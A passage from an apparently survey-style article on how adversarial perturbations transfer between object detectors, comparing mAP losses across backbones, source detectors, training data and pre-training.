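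This makes white-box results a poor predictor of transfer and weakens any explanation based on general fragility. The small YOLOv3 is fragile, but the other detectors mostly don't seem to share its weaknesses. Its MobileNet backbone also differs from those of the other six detectors, which would explain why perturbations made on them transferred poorly to it.

### Newer detectors in the same survey

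In a second test, Nguyen and colleagues made perturbations from several source detectors at once and tried them on a wider range of detectors, using all 5,000 COCO validation images. The table gives the relative mAP drop in percent for some of the detectors that were not sources. The first set of perturbations came from Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50) and YOLOv3, the second from GLIP (Swin-T) and YOLOv3, and the third from Faster R-CNN, YOLOv3, FCOS and SSD.

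| Target | Backbone | Random noise | Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 | GLIP and YOLOv3 | Four sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libra R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 5.2 | 19.8 | 12.1 | 27.6 |
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 5.5 | 16.6 | 12.5 | 25.5 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 5.3 | 15.1 | 12.2 | 23.3 |
| FCOS | ResNet-101 | 4.8 | 14.7 | 11.5 | 24.3 |
| RTMDet-L | Convolutional | 3.8 | 7.4 | 7.0 | 9.9 |
| Grounding DINO | Swin-T | 2.9 | 5.8 | 8.0 | 9.1 |
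| Grounding DINO | Swin-B | 2.5 | 4.1 | 4.9 | 6.1 |
| GLIP | Swin-L | 1.9 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 6.3 |

These results resemble those of Winter and colleagues. DETR again lost about as much as the convolutional detectors with ResNet backbones, and a newer convolutional detector, RTMDet, was much closer to the Swin detectors. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that newer detectors resist transferred attacks better. They suggest that new architectures, training strategies and larger datasets may be responsible, but they did not test these separately.

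Replacing Faster R-CNN with GLIP as a source increased the losses of all three Swin detectors in the table and reduced those of the other five. DINO's losses also increased in Winter and colleagues' benchmark when the source changed from a ResNet-50 to a Swin-T. The increases in the table are small, at 0.5 to 2.1 points, and GLIP and Grounding DINO were also trained similarly with text. Four convolutional sources damaged these Swin detectors more than including GLIP did, so a varied set of sources can matter more than a matching backbone.

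GLIP and Grounding DINO allow a rough comparison of heads, because GLIP predicts boxes densely and Grounding DINO uses a DETR-style decoder. With Swin-T backbones, GLIP lost 7.1% and Grounding DINO lost 5.8% under perturbations from Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3. That gap is much smaller than the gap between either model and the ResNet detectors.

The noise results suggest that the newer detectors are also generally more stable. DETR lost four times as much as the Swin-B Grounding DINO to the first set of perturbations, and over twice as much to random noise. Some of the resistance that researchers attribute to poor transfer may therefore be resistance to any disturbance of the image.

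A detector can also look more resistant on a dataset with mostly large objects, because small objects were more vulnerable on almost every detector. Under the first set of perturbations, the Swin-B Grounding DINO lost 11.9% on small objects and 1.5% on large ones.

### Training data and pre-training

Almost all the detectors in these comparisons were trained on COCO, so they saw the same photographs and learned the same classes. In *An Empirical Study on Cross-Data Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Object Detectors*, Staff, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used TOG to attack detectors with disjoint training sets. According to Bayer and colleagues' summary, perturbations transferred better when the two detectors' training data overlapped more.

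If this holds more widely, published transfer figures may overstate the danger to a detector trained on private images. It may also help explain why transfer between some families is so strong, since a ResNet-50 Faster R-CNN and a ResNet-50 DETR usually share both pre-training and detection images. But shared data does not guarantee strong transfer. In the table of TOG results above, YOLOv3 and the ResNet detectors were all trained on COCO, yet perturbations made on YOLOv3 reduced the ResNet detectors' mAP by less than half.

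Adding more pre-training data appears to have little effect in the one comparison where other things are nearly equal. GLIP's B, C and final Swin-T versions share a basic design and learned from progressively larger sets of images and text. In the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, they lost 7.3%, 6.8% and 7.1% to the perturbations from Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3. GLIP with a Swin-L lost 4.3%, but it has both a larger backbone and more training data. The attack was weak, which may hide a larger effect of pre-training.

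Training routines could also give detectors of different designs the same weakness. Bayer and colleagues found that all 28 of their real-time detectors were sensitive to plain patches of medium grey. They suggest this comes from training, which often uses that grey to pad images or fill the gaps in mosaics of several photographs. A detector might learn that medium grey areas contain no objects. Retraining one detector with a different padding colour would test this, but they left it for future work.
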